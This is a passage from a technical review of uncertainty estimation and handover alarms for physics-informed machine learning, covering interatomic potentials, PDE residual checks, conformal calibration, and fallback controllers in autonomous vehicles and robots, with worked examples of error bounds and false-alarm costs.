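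*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) uses a method designed for this kind of misspecification. For each training example, the method finds the best parameters among those that fit that example exactly. It then samples from the smallest box that contains all these parameters. In the example above, the box runs from 1 to 3.

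They applied the method to a fairly simple potential for tungsten. The range of predictions from 500 sampled models missed 2.1% of held-out energies and 3.3% of forces. It also contained the true values for 13 crystal structures and several kinds of defect and surface, none of which the team had deliberately included in the training data. On surfaces, the error bars were about four times wider than necessary. But an algorithm had chosen the training arrangements to be as varied as possible, so many of these properties may have depended on atomic surroundings fairly similar to those in the training data. A potential trained only on liquid would be a harder test.

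Combining networks of different designs is a more direct way to reduce shared errors. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combined eleven existing potentials, each trained on a broad range of materials, and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. On a test set of over a million atomic arrangements, the rank correlation between the potentials' disagreement and their error was 0.87. For one alloy, discarding fewer than 5% of the arrangements reduced the typical force error from 10 eV per ångström to below 0.1. Carbon was again an exception, with a weaker link between disagreement and error.

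Liu and colleagues also tested a single network that outputs its own confidence. Its rank correlation was also 0.87, but some predictions with moderate confidence had force errors above 10 eV per ångström, so two methods with the same rank correlation can still differ greatly on the worst cases.

An engineer can also train a second, smaller network to predict the first one's errors. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a classifier on a potential's internal features to classify each prediction as reliable or unreliable. On 3.76 million held-out molecules, it was right 71.6% of the time. On the 24% where its confidence was at least 90%, it was right 93.2% of the time.

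An ensemble of four potentials correctly judged whether predictions were reliable for only 57.6% of the same molecules, less than the 60% that comes from calling every prediction reliable. The 60% baseline is a little strict, because the team labelled only the less uncertain half of the predictions reliable. A random half would have scored 50%, so the ensemble did contain some information. The test molecules were new, but the team did not select them for being unlike the training data, so the results don't show how the classifier would do after a large shift.

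In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) trained error predictors on large collections of materials, then applied them to seven datasets of molecules sticking to surfaces. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error reached 0.76 in the best case but was negative in others, where higher uncertainty went with smaller errors. Better features and more training data reduced the number of datasets with a negative correlation from three or four to one.

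Calibration worsened more. Miscalibration was at most about 0.1 on familiar materials, on a scale that ends at 0.5. On the surface datasets, it averaged more than 0.35 for some predictors, even though the team had applied conformal prediction using familiar data. Further training on examples from the new datasets made all the correlations positive, but such training requires quantum calculations for the new problem.

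The last approach measures how unfamiliar an atom's surroundings are. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, sorted the training surroundings of each chemical element into clusters. For an atom with features $z$, they find the nearest cluster, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and calculate

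$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\theta}\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

A higher grade means an atom's surroundings are further from anything in the training data. The threshold $\theta$ is set so that only 2% to 5% of training atoms have a grade above 1. Calculating the grade adds only a few percent to the computation a simulation needs.

The choice of features was critical. The network's last hidden layer contains at most 17 independent numbers, but the positions of seven neighbours have 18 degrees of freedom after removing rotations, so different surroundings can produce identical features. A richer set of features shrank towards zero as a crystal stretched and neighbours moved out of range. Zero lay within the training distribution, so the atoms resembled the training data. The team fixed this by recording the size of the features separately.

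### Why the studies disagree about ensembles

| Source of the uncertainty | Test | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks of one design (Mehdi and colleagues) | Held-out molecules | 0.23 |
| Three networks of one design (Lysogorskiy and colleagues) | Unfamiliar materials | 0.80 |
| Eleven networks of different designs (Liu and colleagues) | Three groups of materials | 0.82 to 0.92 |
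| Distance from training surroundings (Lysogorskiy and colleagues) | Unfamiliar materials | 0.62 |
| Pre-trained error predictors (Schmid and colleagues) | Molecules on surfaces | Below zero to 0.76 |

Ensembles of a single design have both the lowest ensemble figure, 0.23, and one of the highest, 0.80. The studies used different networks, and some measured errors in energies and others in forces. The variety of the test set probably matters too.

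A test set could be half an easy material and half a hard one, with every hard case having a larger error and a larger uncertainty than any easy case. If error and uncertainty are unrelated within each material, their rank correlation over the whole set is still 0.75. An engineer could use this uncertainty to send the hard material to a quantum calculation, but not to choose which arrangements of one material to send. In Liu and colleagues' three groups, the force errors ranged over about 13 powers of ten, so this effect could be large there. Lu and colleagues compared arrangements of a single element, and the uncertainty was much less useful.

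### Dividing the work between the law and the data

In both fields, a built-in law prevents some errors, but others still depend on the data. For example, conservation fixes the total heat in a rod but not where the heat is, and symmetry determines how a crystal's energy changes when it rotates but not when it stretches. The error bars have to describe the remaining errors, and these studies based them on disagreement between networks, distance from the training data, or a record of past errors.

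A law can still make such a measure more selective. Lysogorskiy and colleagues calculate their grade from features that stay the same under rotation, so rotating a crystal doesn't change its grade. When they stretched or compressed crystals far enough, the grade rose above 1. The symmetry therefore prevents needless handovers for rotated crystals, while useful ones are still triggered when a crystal is far from the training data. But the grade doesn't measure error in electronvolts, so choosing a handover threshold still requires some cases with known errors, preferably from the region where the potential will be used.

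## Can the violation of a known law serve as the alarm?

An engineer can also leave a law out of the model and check each prediction against it. The residual, which measures how far the prediction violates the law, then serves as the alarm. Computing it requires only the prediction and the law's equation, so the check works even when the true solution is unknown.

A law built into the model can't serve as the alarm, because its residual is zero even when the prediction is badly wrong. An engineer with several laws can build some into the model and keep others as checks. For a fluid, the model could enforce conservation of mass, leaving the momentum equation as the check.

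Even a penalty may weaken the alarm. In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) trained networks to predict airflow around wing sections, with and without a penalty on the residual. Across test cases, the rank correlation between residual and error was 0.40 with the penalty and 0.61 without. A likely reason is that the penalty lowers residuals even where it doesn't lower errors. But the networks also differed in accuracy. The one trained without the penalty had smaller velocity errors but twice as much error in pressure on the wing surface.

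### Calibrating the residual without labels

An alarm needs a threshold. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, set one with a variant of split conformal prediction that needs no solved cases:

1. Draw starting conditions from the range in which the model will be used, and run the model on each.
2. Put each prediction into the equation, using differences between neighbouring grid points as derivatives. This gives a residual at every place and time.
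3. Divide each residual by the typical spread of residuals at that point, and take the largest result as the prediction's score.
4. Choose the threshold from the sorted scores as usual. With 1,000 starting conditions and a tolerated rejection rate of 10%, it is the 901st smallest score.
5. Accept a new prediction if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, send its starting condition to a numerical solver.

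Ordinary conformal prediction needs the true answers to measure errors, but this method doesn't, because the true solution's residual is known in advance to be zero. A second version sets a separate threshold for each grid cell, which shows where a prediction violates the equation.

The theorem guarantees that a new prediction passes with probability at least 90%, provided its starting condition is exchangeable with those used for calibration. That limits how often the machine hands over, but not how wrong the accepted predictions are. If all of a model's predictions are poor, about 90% of them still pass. Gopakumar and colleagues showed this with a good and a bad model of a moving pulse. Both had the guaranteed coverage, but the bad model's limits were much wider. They suggest computing the residual of one trusted simulation to learn what size of residual is normal.

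The tests applied the method to Fourier neural operators on three problems. For waves, the residual revealed noise where the field should have been flat, although the prediction looked accurate. For a fluid, mass and momentum had separately calibrated limits, so an engineer can reject a prediction that exceeds both. For a magnetised plasma, there were five equations to check.

They also applied it to two models for fusion reactors. One predicts how blobs of hot plasma move and runs about a million times faster than the usual solver. The residual of its temperature equation roughly followed the true error. The other predicts the magnetic field for a given placement of the reactor's coils. Its residual flagged predicted fields that could not hold a plasma in balance, so designers could discard them or run a full simulation.

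An appendix compares the method with others at a target coverage of 95%. Each table cell gives coverage for starting conditions from the training range, then from a different range.

| Method | Wave | Fluid | Plasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 97%, 90% | 82%, 44% | 41%, 17% |
| Ensemble | 98%, 83% | 91%, 31% | 78%, 40% |
| Bayesian network | 97%, 92% | 90%, 85% | 90%, 62% |
| Conformal, with labels | 96%, 96% | 96%, 96% | 96%, 96% |
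| Conformal, residual only | 96%, 95% | 95%, 96% | 96%, 96% |

The last row gives the share of residuals within their limits, while the other rows concern the physical quantities, so it is not comparable with them. In the new range, the model's measured error was about 140 times larger for the wave, 35 times for the fluid and 21 times for the plasma, yet about 95% of the residuals stayed within their limits. Either the residuals barely grew or the limits also came from the new range. Either way, an alarm based on those limits would have flagged only about 5% of the output. To detect a shift, an engineer should keep the limits from the familiar range and check whether the share of flagged output rises.

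Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their limits apply to the residual, and that converting them into limits on temperature or velocity is difficult. The method's advantages are that it needs no labels and runs faster than an ensemble, taking 82 seconds on the plasma problem compared with 235 for the ensemble.

### A perfect residual and a wrong answer

A frictionless oscillator shows why the conversion is difficult. Its position obeys

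$$x'' + \omega^2 x = 0.$$

Suppose the true motion is $A\cos\omega t$ and the model predicts $-A\cos\omega t$, which has the right amplitude and frequency but is half a cycle out of phase. The prediction satisfies the equation of motion, so its residual is always zero, and its energy is constant and correct. But at the start and every half cycle after that, the prediction is off by $2A$, the largest possible error between two oscillations of amplitude $A$.

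Such errors also occur in less artificial problems. Jabbary and Ghanavati point out that a prediction of smooth, almost undisturbed air can have a residual near zero and still be entirely wrong, because it leaves out the wing's effect. The braking model from earlier has the same weakness, since its prediction for an icy road satisfies its dry-road equation perfectly.

In the oscillator, the mistake is visible at the starting position, because the true solution starts at $A$ and the prediction starts at $-A$. A neural operator receives the starting state as an input, but a residual computed only from its outputs would not detect a jump between that input and the first predicted step. The check should therefore include the known starting state.

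### When a small residual limits the error

Let $e$ be the prediction minus the truth. Subtracting the true equation from the predicted one gives $e'' + \omega^2 e = r$, where $r$ is the residual. If $r$ never exceeds $R$ in size, then

$$|e(t)| \le \sqrt{e(0)^2 + \bigl(e'(0)/\omega\bigr)^2} + \frac{Rt}{\omega}.$$

The square-root term is the error due to a wrong start, and it does not shrink over time. For the prediction that is half a cycle off, it equals $2A$. If the start is exactly right, $\omega$ is 1 per second and $R$ is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is at most 0.1 metres after 10 seconds. After 1,000 seconds the limit is 10 metres, which is too large to be useful for an oscillation of 1 metre.

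The error bound is tighter for a system in which past errors shrink over time. Take a cooling object whose temperature error $e$ obeys $e' + ce = r$, where $r$ is the residual and $c = 0.1$ per minute. If the starting temperature is right and the residual never exceeds 0.05 degrees per minute in magnitude, the error never exceeds $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$ degrees. *Residual-based error bound for physics-informed neural networks* (2023) extends this calculation to first-order linear equations in two dimensions with known boundary values. If $c$ were $-0.1$ instead, errors would grow, and the same residual could produce an error of about 200 degrees after an hour.

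The bounds for more complicated equations have the same components. *Mathematical Modeling of Cancer-Bacterial Therapy* (2026) proves that small residuals in the equations, the starting condition and the boundary condition together imply a small error, but the constant linking them grows exponentially with time. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) shows that for some flows the constant can grow without limit as viscosity approaches zero and sharp fronts form. A residual that averages the equation over small regions still works for these flows. The review also describes an equation from optimal control for which a small mean squared residual doesn't ensure a small error.

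No bound can cover every prediction when an equation has two solutions. Both solutions of the Liouville equation from earlier, for example, have a residual of zero. For nonlinear equations, *StablePDENet* (2026) therefore proves a bound that applies only near the right solution, and notes that the bound doesn't certify the trained model as a whole. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) likewise limits its bound to predictions within a radius that depends on the equation.

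These theorems also concern the residual everywhere, but a network can satisfy an equation at every collocation point and still be wrong between them. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) addresses this by using a limit on how steep the network can be. This limit can come from a crude estimate.

### How well does the residual pick out bad predictions?

Without a bound, a residual may still rank predictions well enough for a machine that hands over a fixed share of cases. With a stronger network for the wing sections, Jabbary and Ghanavati found a rank correlation of 0.61 between residual and error. Rejecting the 10% of cases with the highest residuals achieved about 67% of the error reduction that a perfect ranking would have. Combining the residual with an ensemble's disagreement raised this to about 91%, so the two measures provide partly different information.

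Results under shift were uneven. For the weaker network, the correlation was 0.75 when the Reynolds number, which depends on the air's speed, lay outside the training range, but only 0.31 when the wing's angle did. For a network trained on wing sections, the residual far from the object was about seven times higher with a cylinder than with familiar wings, after adjusting for airspeed, so an alarm would have caught that case.

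The reference solutions also had nonzero residuals, because the check used a coarse grid and left out part of the turbulence model. These residuals can mask small errors. On a set of smoother flows, where the equation has no turbulence terms, the correlation was 0.77.

Lowering the residual did not correct the prediction. When a learned correction ran for three rounds, the velocity error fell by 42% while the residual rose almost fivefold. Adjusting a prediction until it no longer triggers the alarm can therefore leave the error in place.

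Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, uses the residual $R(x)$ to vary the width of an interval in physical units:

$$f(x) \pm \hat q\,\bigl(1 + \lambda|R(x)|\bigr).$$

Here $\hat q$ comes from cases with known answers, so the usual conformal guarantee applies to the physical quantity. Coverage was close to the 90% target on the problems tested, but wider intervals did not always indicate larger errors. In a heat problem, the residual and the error were negatively correlated, so the intervals tended to be wider where the errors were smaller.

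For simulations that run step by step, Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, turn the residual into a continuous alarm:

$$\eta_t = a\,\frac{\lVert r_t\rVert}{\lVert u_t\rVert} + (1-a)\,\eta_{t-1}.$$

This is a running average of the ratio of the residual $r_t$ to the size of the solution $u_t$. When it crosses a threshold, a numerical solver replaces the network for a while, then the network resumes. Dividing by the solution's size matters because the systems studied lose energy. If a solution shrinks tenfold, its raw residual may shrink tenfold too, even if the relative error is unchanged. Averaging suppresses brief spikes but causes a delay. With $a = 0.1$, a ratio that jumps from 0 to 1 takes seven steps to push the average above 0.5.

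On six equations, the average followed the true error closely, and the solver's interventions kept long simulations from drifting. All six describe systems that lose energy, where old errors tend to fade. Roy and colleagues leave chaotic systems and undamped waves to later work. These are harder for the reasons the oscillator shows.

### Later times and chains of models

A threshold calibrated on one stretch of time may not suit the next. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, study a simple case in which every value on a grid of $p$ points drifts upwards at rate $c$. The starting values are independent and normal with variance 1. The distance between the data at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

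$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2p}\;|c|\,|t_1-t_2|}{2}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A general theorem subtracts roughly this distance from the promised coverage. For a drift of 0.1 and a target of 90%, the guarantee falls to about 84% with one grid point and 38% with 100. With 10,000 points, nothing is left. Actual coverage may be higher, but the theorem no longer ensures it. Stiller and colleagues recommend calibrating on a coarser grid or only on the region of interest. For linear equations with normal starting conditions, they can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration cases, though on a fine grid the intervals may become infinitely wide.

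With the label-free method, an engineer can run the model further and recalibrate at the later times, but the limits would then widen with the model's own drift, and the alarm would not go off.

Connecting models in a chain creates a similar shift, because each model changes the inputs of the next. Chin trained three neural operators to predict an electromagnetic field, temperature and the deformation of a heated structure. When the structural model received true temperatures, its intervals had 84.9% coverage. When it received the thermal model's predictions, coverage fell to 26.7%. Its average error rose only from 2.4% to 6.7%, but the intervals were sized for the smaller errors. In an earlier test, adding random noise of a matching size to the true temperatures had lowered coverage by only 5.7 percentage points. Random noise was a poor substitute for real prediction errors because those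 are concentrated in particular regions.

Checking whether a model's inputs look familiar may not reveal the problem. Chin's first version of the paper included a theorem that bounded the loss of coverage by the change in the input distribution, but a counterexample forced a correction. In the counterexample, the true input is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the first model wrongly turns $x$ into $3 - x$. The next model's inputs look normal because they are also spread evenly between 1 and 2. But a true value of 1.2 has become 1.8, and if the next model passes values on with very narrow intervals, almost every interval misses the true value.

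A residual check on the last model alone could miss this too. A structure's predicted deformation can satisfy the equations for the temperature the model received, even if that temperature is wrong. Each stage therefore needs its own check, and the first stage needs a comparison with measurements.

### Could the predicted motion happen?

Robots and cars can check a planned movement before carrying it out. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) describes several such checks. The CommonRoad drivability checker, for instance, tests whether a planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and is possible under a specified model of the vehicle. Another method tests whether a plan crosses regions that other road users could reach.

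Whether a violation raises the alarm depends on the model specified for the check. A plan to stop from 15 metres per second within 15 metres requires a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared. Tyres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8 allow 7.8, so the plan passes. On ice with a coefficient of 0.2 they allow only 2.0, but a checker still set to 0.8 would approve the same plan.

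Or tested checks that use a learned model of motion instead of a known law. The data were 3.2-second recordings of a small pusher moving across a surface, with its positions and the commands it received. The test used 5,250 recordings with either the positions or the commands altered, and 700 unchanged recordings. A score based on how far each step departed from the learned model's prediction ranked an altered recording above an unchanged one 98.2% of the time. The figure was 95.7% for a score that took the largest of several warning signs, and 59.2% for one based only on how abruptly the positions changed.

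The test favoured the score that performed best, because altering only the positions or only the commands makes the two disagree. It also had no labels for which movements were physically possible. A high score shows disagreement with a model that learned from past motion, and that model might be wrong on a new surface.

### Comparing a vehicle's sensors

Checking the law against measurements avoids part of this problem. Suppose a car brakes hard on ice. Its dry-road model predicts a deceleration of 7.8 metres per second squared, which satisfies the model's own equation, but the accelerometer measures 2.0, which violates it. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is almost 12 standard deviations, so one reading is enough to trigger a handover.

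The alarm comes only after hard braking has begun. A car rolling straight ahead moves the same way on ice as on asphalt. In this simple model, even gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared does not trigger the alarm, because ice allows deceleration of up to 2.0 metres per second squared.

Sensors can also be checked against each other without any assumption about friction. The change in a car's speed must equal its acceleration added up over time. If the wheels lock on ice, the wheel sensors indicate a speed of zero after one second, while the accelerometer implies that the car is still moving at 13 metres per second. The mismatch could come from sliding or from a broken sensor, and the two sensors alone can't distinguish these cases, but a satellite speed reading could.

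Thresholds for such checks must allow for ordinary disturbances. A 5% slope changes the accelerometer's reading by about 0.5 metres per second squared, and a constant sensor error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a speed error of 3 metres per second after a minute. The checks miss faults smaller than these allowances and faults that affect both sensors in matching ways. An adversary may also be able to produce inputs that obey the law, which the checks would accept.

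## Does this trigger handovers well enough in vehicles and robots?

An alarm is worth having only if something safer can happen once it goes off. A self-driving car or robot that can defer runs a loop with four parts, many times a second:

1. A learned component proposes an action, such as a path for the next few seconds.
2. A monitor calculates how safe or how reliable the proposal is.
3. A switching rule compares that number with a threshold.
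4. If the number is on the wrong side, a fallback takes over.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple form of the rule. Let $V(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive in states $x$ from which the vehicle can still stay safe. The command is then

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } V(x) \ge \delta,\\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

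The buffer $\delta > 0$ triggers the switch before the margin runs out. If the car can't continue its trip, the fallback has to bring it safely to a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still on the hard shoulder.

Some alarms come too late for any fallback to work. At 15 metres per second, a car needs about 57 metres to stop on ice. If the car detects the ice 20 metres from a stationary lorry and has no room to steer around it, the alarm is correct but no command can prevent a crash.

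Delay makes this worse. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, writes the distance a machine needs as

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts, $a$ the deceleration and $m$ a margin. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet hides everything beyond 0.8 metres, the robot should already be slowing down, however confident its planner is.

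### Switching to a physical model

*Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a physical model as the fallback for predicting how an obstacle such as a swinging cable will move, so that a robot can avoid it. A fast neural network normally makes the predictions, and a monitor compares them with what the camera then records. Conformal prediction sets an error threshold so that about 90% of errors on familiar motion fall below it. When an error exceeds the threshold, the slower physical model learns from the recent images and takes over.

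A port-Hamiltonian model describes motion through energy. In its basic form,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (J-R)\,\nabla H(x) + Gu, \qquad y = G^\top \nabla H(x).$$

Here $H$ is the stored energy, $J$ moves energy between parts of the system, $R$ removes it through friction, and $G$ lets an outside input $u$ add or remove some. $J$ is antisymmetric, which means that $J^\top = -J$, so it contributes nothing to the total. The energy therefore changes at the rate

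$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H + y^\top u \;\le\; y^\top u.$$

For a weight on a spring with displacement $q$ and momentum $p$, the energy is $H = p^2/2m + kq^2/2$, and the model reduces to $dq/dt = p/m$ and $dp/dt = -kq - cp/m$. Whatever function the model learns for $H$, the stored energy can't rise faster than outside sources supply it.

Tan and colleagues assume they know the form of $J$ and $R$ but not the energy function $H$, so they give $H$ a Gaussian process prior. The equation is linear in $H$, so uncertainty about the energy carries over to the motion. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to get error bars from this by drawing many energy functions from the posterior, solving the equations for each, and measuring how far the resulting motions spread. All of these motions obey the assumed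 energy balance, so the spread can't include uncertainty about whether that balance is correct.

The nominal network learned from 100,000 simulated observations of a swinging rigid body. The team then filmed a 42 cm spring fixed at both ends and had the network predict its motion. The network's errors rose well above the threshold, so the alarm worked. The physical model, a retrained network and an ordinary Gaussian process all learned from the first 80% of the 234 frames, and the physical model had the lowest error throughout the rest.

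The result is promising for accuracy with very little data. It is weaker evidence about deferral, because the test used one spring and didn't check whether error bars covered the true motion. To save computation, the method solves the equations for a single energy function drawn from the posterior, so its predictions have no spread. A robot would therefore have no tested signal for when to stop relying on the fallback.

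The fallback also needs time. At the camera's full rate of 226 frames per second, the training frames cover 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 12 metres. The alarm depends on observed errors, so the obstacle has to move unexpectedly before the switch can happen.

Tan and colleagues interpret an error above the threshold as a 90% probability that the motion is unfamiliar, but the threshold only limits how often familiar motion exceeds it, to about 10% of the time. Suppose one object in 100 moves in an unfamiliar way and always sets off the alarm. Among 1,000 objects, there would be 10 correct alarms and about 99 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct would be about 9%.

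### Slowing down instead of switching

A vehicle can also respond to uncertainty gradually. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, did this with a full-sized off-road vehicle. Equations for the tyres, engine and brakes predict the forces on it, and small neural networks correct them. The covariance $P$ of the vehicle's position, heading and speed grows at each step according to

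$$P_{t+1} = A_tP_tA_t^\top + Q_t\,\Delta t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ comes from the physical equations and carries earlier errors forward. A heading error of 3 degrees, for example, becomes a sideways error of about half a metre after 10 metres of travel. A network learns $Q_t$, the uncertainty that each new step adds.

The team removed parts of the model one at a time and measured how well the predicted distributions matched recorded drives. Removing the physical structure made the match much worse, while changing the networks' size made little difference. This is good evidence that physics can improve a vehicle's error bars in conditions roughly like those it was trained on. The team didn't hold out an unfamiliar surface, so the comparison doesn't show whether physics also helps under distribution shift.

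The controller compares about 18,000 command sequences, each five seconds long. For each sequence, it checks several points spread around the predicted state and judges the sequence by the worst one. In an open field, none of the points hits an obstacle, so the vehicle drives fast. Between two trees, it slows down until the spread of points fits through the gap. The vehicle covered 3.3 km of fields, woods and trails without a map, at an average of 6.2 metres per second. An earlier version that used hand-written speed limits had rolled into a ditch at a similar narrow gap.

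Extra caution added fairly little driving time. On a 1.9 km stretch of trail, placing the points twice as far out raised it from 179 to 204 seconds, or 14%.

But Gibson and colleagues say that their model estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. It has no visual input for the surface, so it could not account for the mud when the vehicle turned in a muddy field. The vehicle slid three times, at up to 5 metres per second sideways, and hit nothing. Its sideways margin widened only once it was sliding, when it was already in danger. The margins also depend partly on tuning, because the raw uncertainty was too large for tight spaces and the team shrank it with hand-chosen settings that stand in for steering corrections along the way.

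Safety filters are another gradual response. As Drgoňa and colleagues describe them, a filter looks for the command closest to the learned one that still keeps the predicted state safe:

$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{learned}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u),\;\; h(x_t,u)\ge 0.$$

As with the earlier feasibility checks, the result is only as reliable as the model $f$. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2026 filter by Yun and Azizan that avoids abrupt switches by widening its margin as epistemic uncertainty grows. Its safety then depends on calibration, because the margin will be too small if the uncertainty estimate is too low on an unfamiliar input.

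*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in the filter itself. A physics-informed network learns which states are safe, and the team then runs simulations from many randomly chosen states that the network marks as safe. If some end in failure, the team applies a stricter limit. The sampling gives a statistical guarantee. If none of 3,000 independent states leads to failure, for instance, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the method assumes the simulator's equations are right, so the guarantee doesn't cover a wrong friction coefficient.

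### What false alarms cost

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measures both how well a monitor finds failures and how the fallback affects the driving. The learned driver scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. The uncertainty measure, cluster entropy, groups 100 of these paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each. If $s_a$ is the share of the total score in direction $a$, cluster entropy is $-\sum_a s_a\ln s_a$. It is zero when one direction has the whole score and about 1.6 when all five have equal shares. The alarm goes off above 0.8.

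A failure meant a driving score of zero, for example because the planned path left the road. The driver failed in 15.6% of the test scenes. Cluster entropy caught 62.8% of those failures, the best result of the four measures. It classified 73.6% of all scenes correctly, compared with 84.4% for a monitor that never raised the alarm. These figures imply that cluster entropy raised false alarms in about 24% of the scenes where the driver did not fail.

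After an alarm, the fallback chose the closest of 20 paths that score well on average. With every measure, the score for avoiding collisions rose from 98.4 to at least 99.1. But the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and the overall driving score fell from 90.3 to between 63 and 66.

A loss this large is puzzling, because cluster entropy would flag about 30% of scenes at that threshold. Even if the car made no progress in any of them, the average should have stayed above 56. The fallback may have replaced many more paths than these figures suggest, so the loss may be specific to this setup. The test also scored four-second plans separately, so it didn't measure what happens when a car stops repeatedly in traffic.

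Failures should be much rarer in ordinary driving, and this makes alarms less informative. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 decisions are failures, the monitor still catches 62.8% of them, and the false-alarm rate is only 5%:

| | Failures | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 63 | 495 |
| No alarm | 37 | 9,405 |

About one alarm in nine is real. With the earlier losses of 100 for an error and 5 for a handover, the monitor is still worthwhile because it reduces the total loss from 10,000 to 6,490. With a false-alarm rate of 24%, there would be about 2,400 false alarms, and only one alarm in 39 would be real. The total loss would rise to around 16,000, so the car would do better with no monitor.

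The assumed 5% is generous. Sima and colleagues also report results for a closely related measure, semantic entropy, at several thresholds. The false-alarm rates below follow from its accuracy at each threshold.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 26% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 21% |
| 1.4 | 11% | 4% |

A false-alarm rate near 5% therefore meant catching 11% of failures, not 63%. In the example, that would mean 11 real alarms and about 420 false ones.

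Sima and colleagues themselves propose adjusting the network during the drive to lower cluster entropy. This raised the driving score to 92.6, with almost no loss of progress. In one of their examples, however, the original driver was confident in a bad path, and the adjustment did not change its choice. The monitor would also fail to flag such a mistake, because the entropy is low.

### Mistakes that last

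A car makes many decisions in a single drive, but successive camera images are almost identical, so whatever hides a danger from the monitor in one image usually hides it in the next. The chance of ten misses in a row is therefore higher than the roughly 1 in 20,000 ($0.372^{10}$) expected if misses were independent.

If the monitor can never detect 30% of failures, such as those due to black ice, and misses each of the others about 10% of the time, its miss rate on a single image is about 37%. After ten images it has found nearly all the detectable failures, but its overall miss rate is still 30%.

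False alarms cluster as well. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 decisions take about 17 minutes. If 495 false alarms were spread evenly over that time, there would be one every two seconds, which no driver would tolerate. They might instead come in ten episodes of about five seconds each, perhaps whenever the sun is low. A switching rule that waits for several alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms but keep these episodes, and it would delay the response to every real alarm. Counting episodes is a better way to judge a monitor than counting images, because 10,000 images from one wet evening are close to a single test of how it performs on wet evenings.

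### When the fallback is out of its range

A fallback often depends on the same assumptions as the component it replaces. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an icy road that neither the learned driver nor its safety filter accounts for. Even a monitor that works perfectly could hand control to an emergency braking system designed for dry asphalt.

Gibson and colleagues planned five seconds ahead because their vehicle could stop within that time from its top speed of 13.4 metres per second. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2, stopping from that speed takes 6.8 seconds, so a plan that ended safely at rest in the model would leave the real vehicle still moving. People have a similar problem, because a driver who takes over on black ice may not see it.

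A fallback with different sensors can help with some failures. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors after a power failure has cut off all external positioning. This suits a blackout, but its estimate of the vehicle's motion could be badly wrong on ice, where locked wheels register a speed of zero even while the vehicle slides.

Planning for low grip in advance avoids some of the trouble. A 2019 planner by Alsterda and colleagues, discussed by Zheng and colleagues, prepares one plan for normal grip and another for low grip. Both plans begin with the same commands, so the car can delay choosing until it has measured the road's grip. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead can stop within that distance from 25 metres per second if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but only from 12.5 if it is 0.2. A car that keeps both plans possible would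 slow from 15 to 12.5 metres per second before it reached the suspected ice, but someone still has to decide when ice is plausible.

### Motion, meaning and intention

Physics helps much less when the uncertainty is about what a scene means. A car's motion depends on a few quantities, such as mass and grip, through equations that hold on every road. No comparable equation connects the pixels of a police officer's raised hand with an order to stop, and a plan to drive past the officer at a steady speed is consistent with the laws of motion.

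Zheng and colleagues find this division throughout their review. Methods for physical hazards often come with proofs, while those for misunderstood or unfamiliar scenes rely mostly on testing. Some proofs cover image classifiers, but they assume a limit on how much the image can change, such as a maximum noise level per pixel, and nobody can state such a limit for everything that might appear on a road.

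Gibson and colleagues' vehicle had this problem at a creek. Reflections from the water made the laser scanner's map show a deep ditch that did not exist, and the vehicle stopped and reversed. The physical model treated the mapped ditch correctly.

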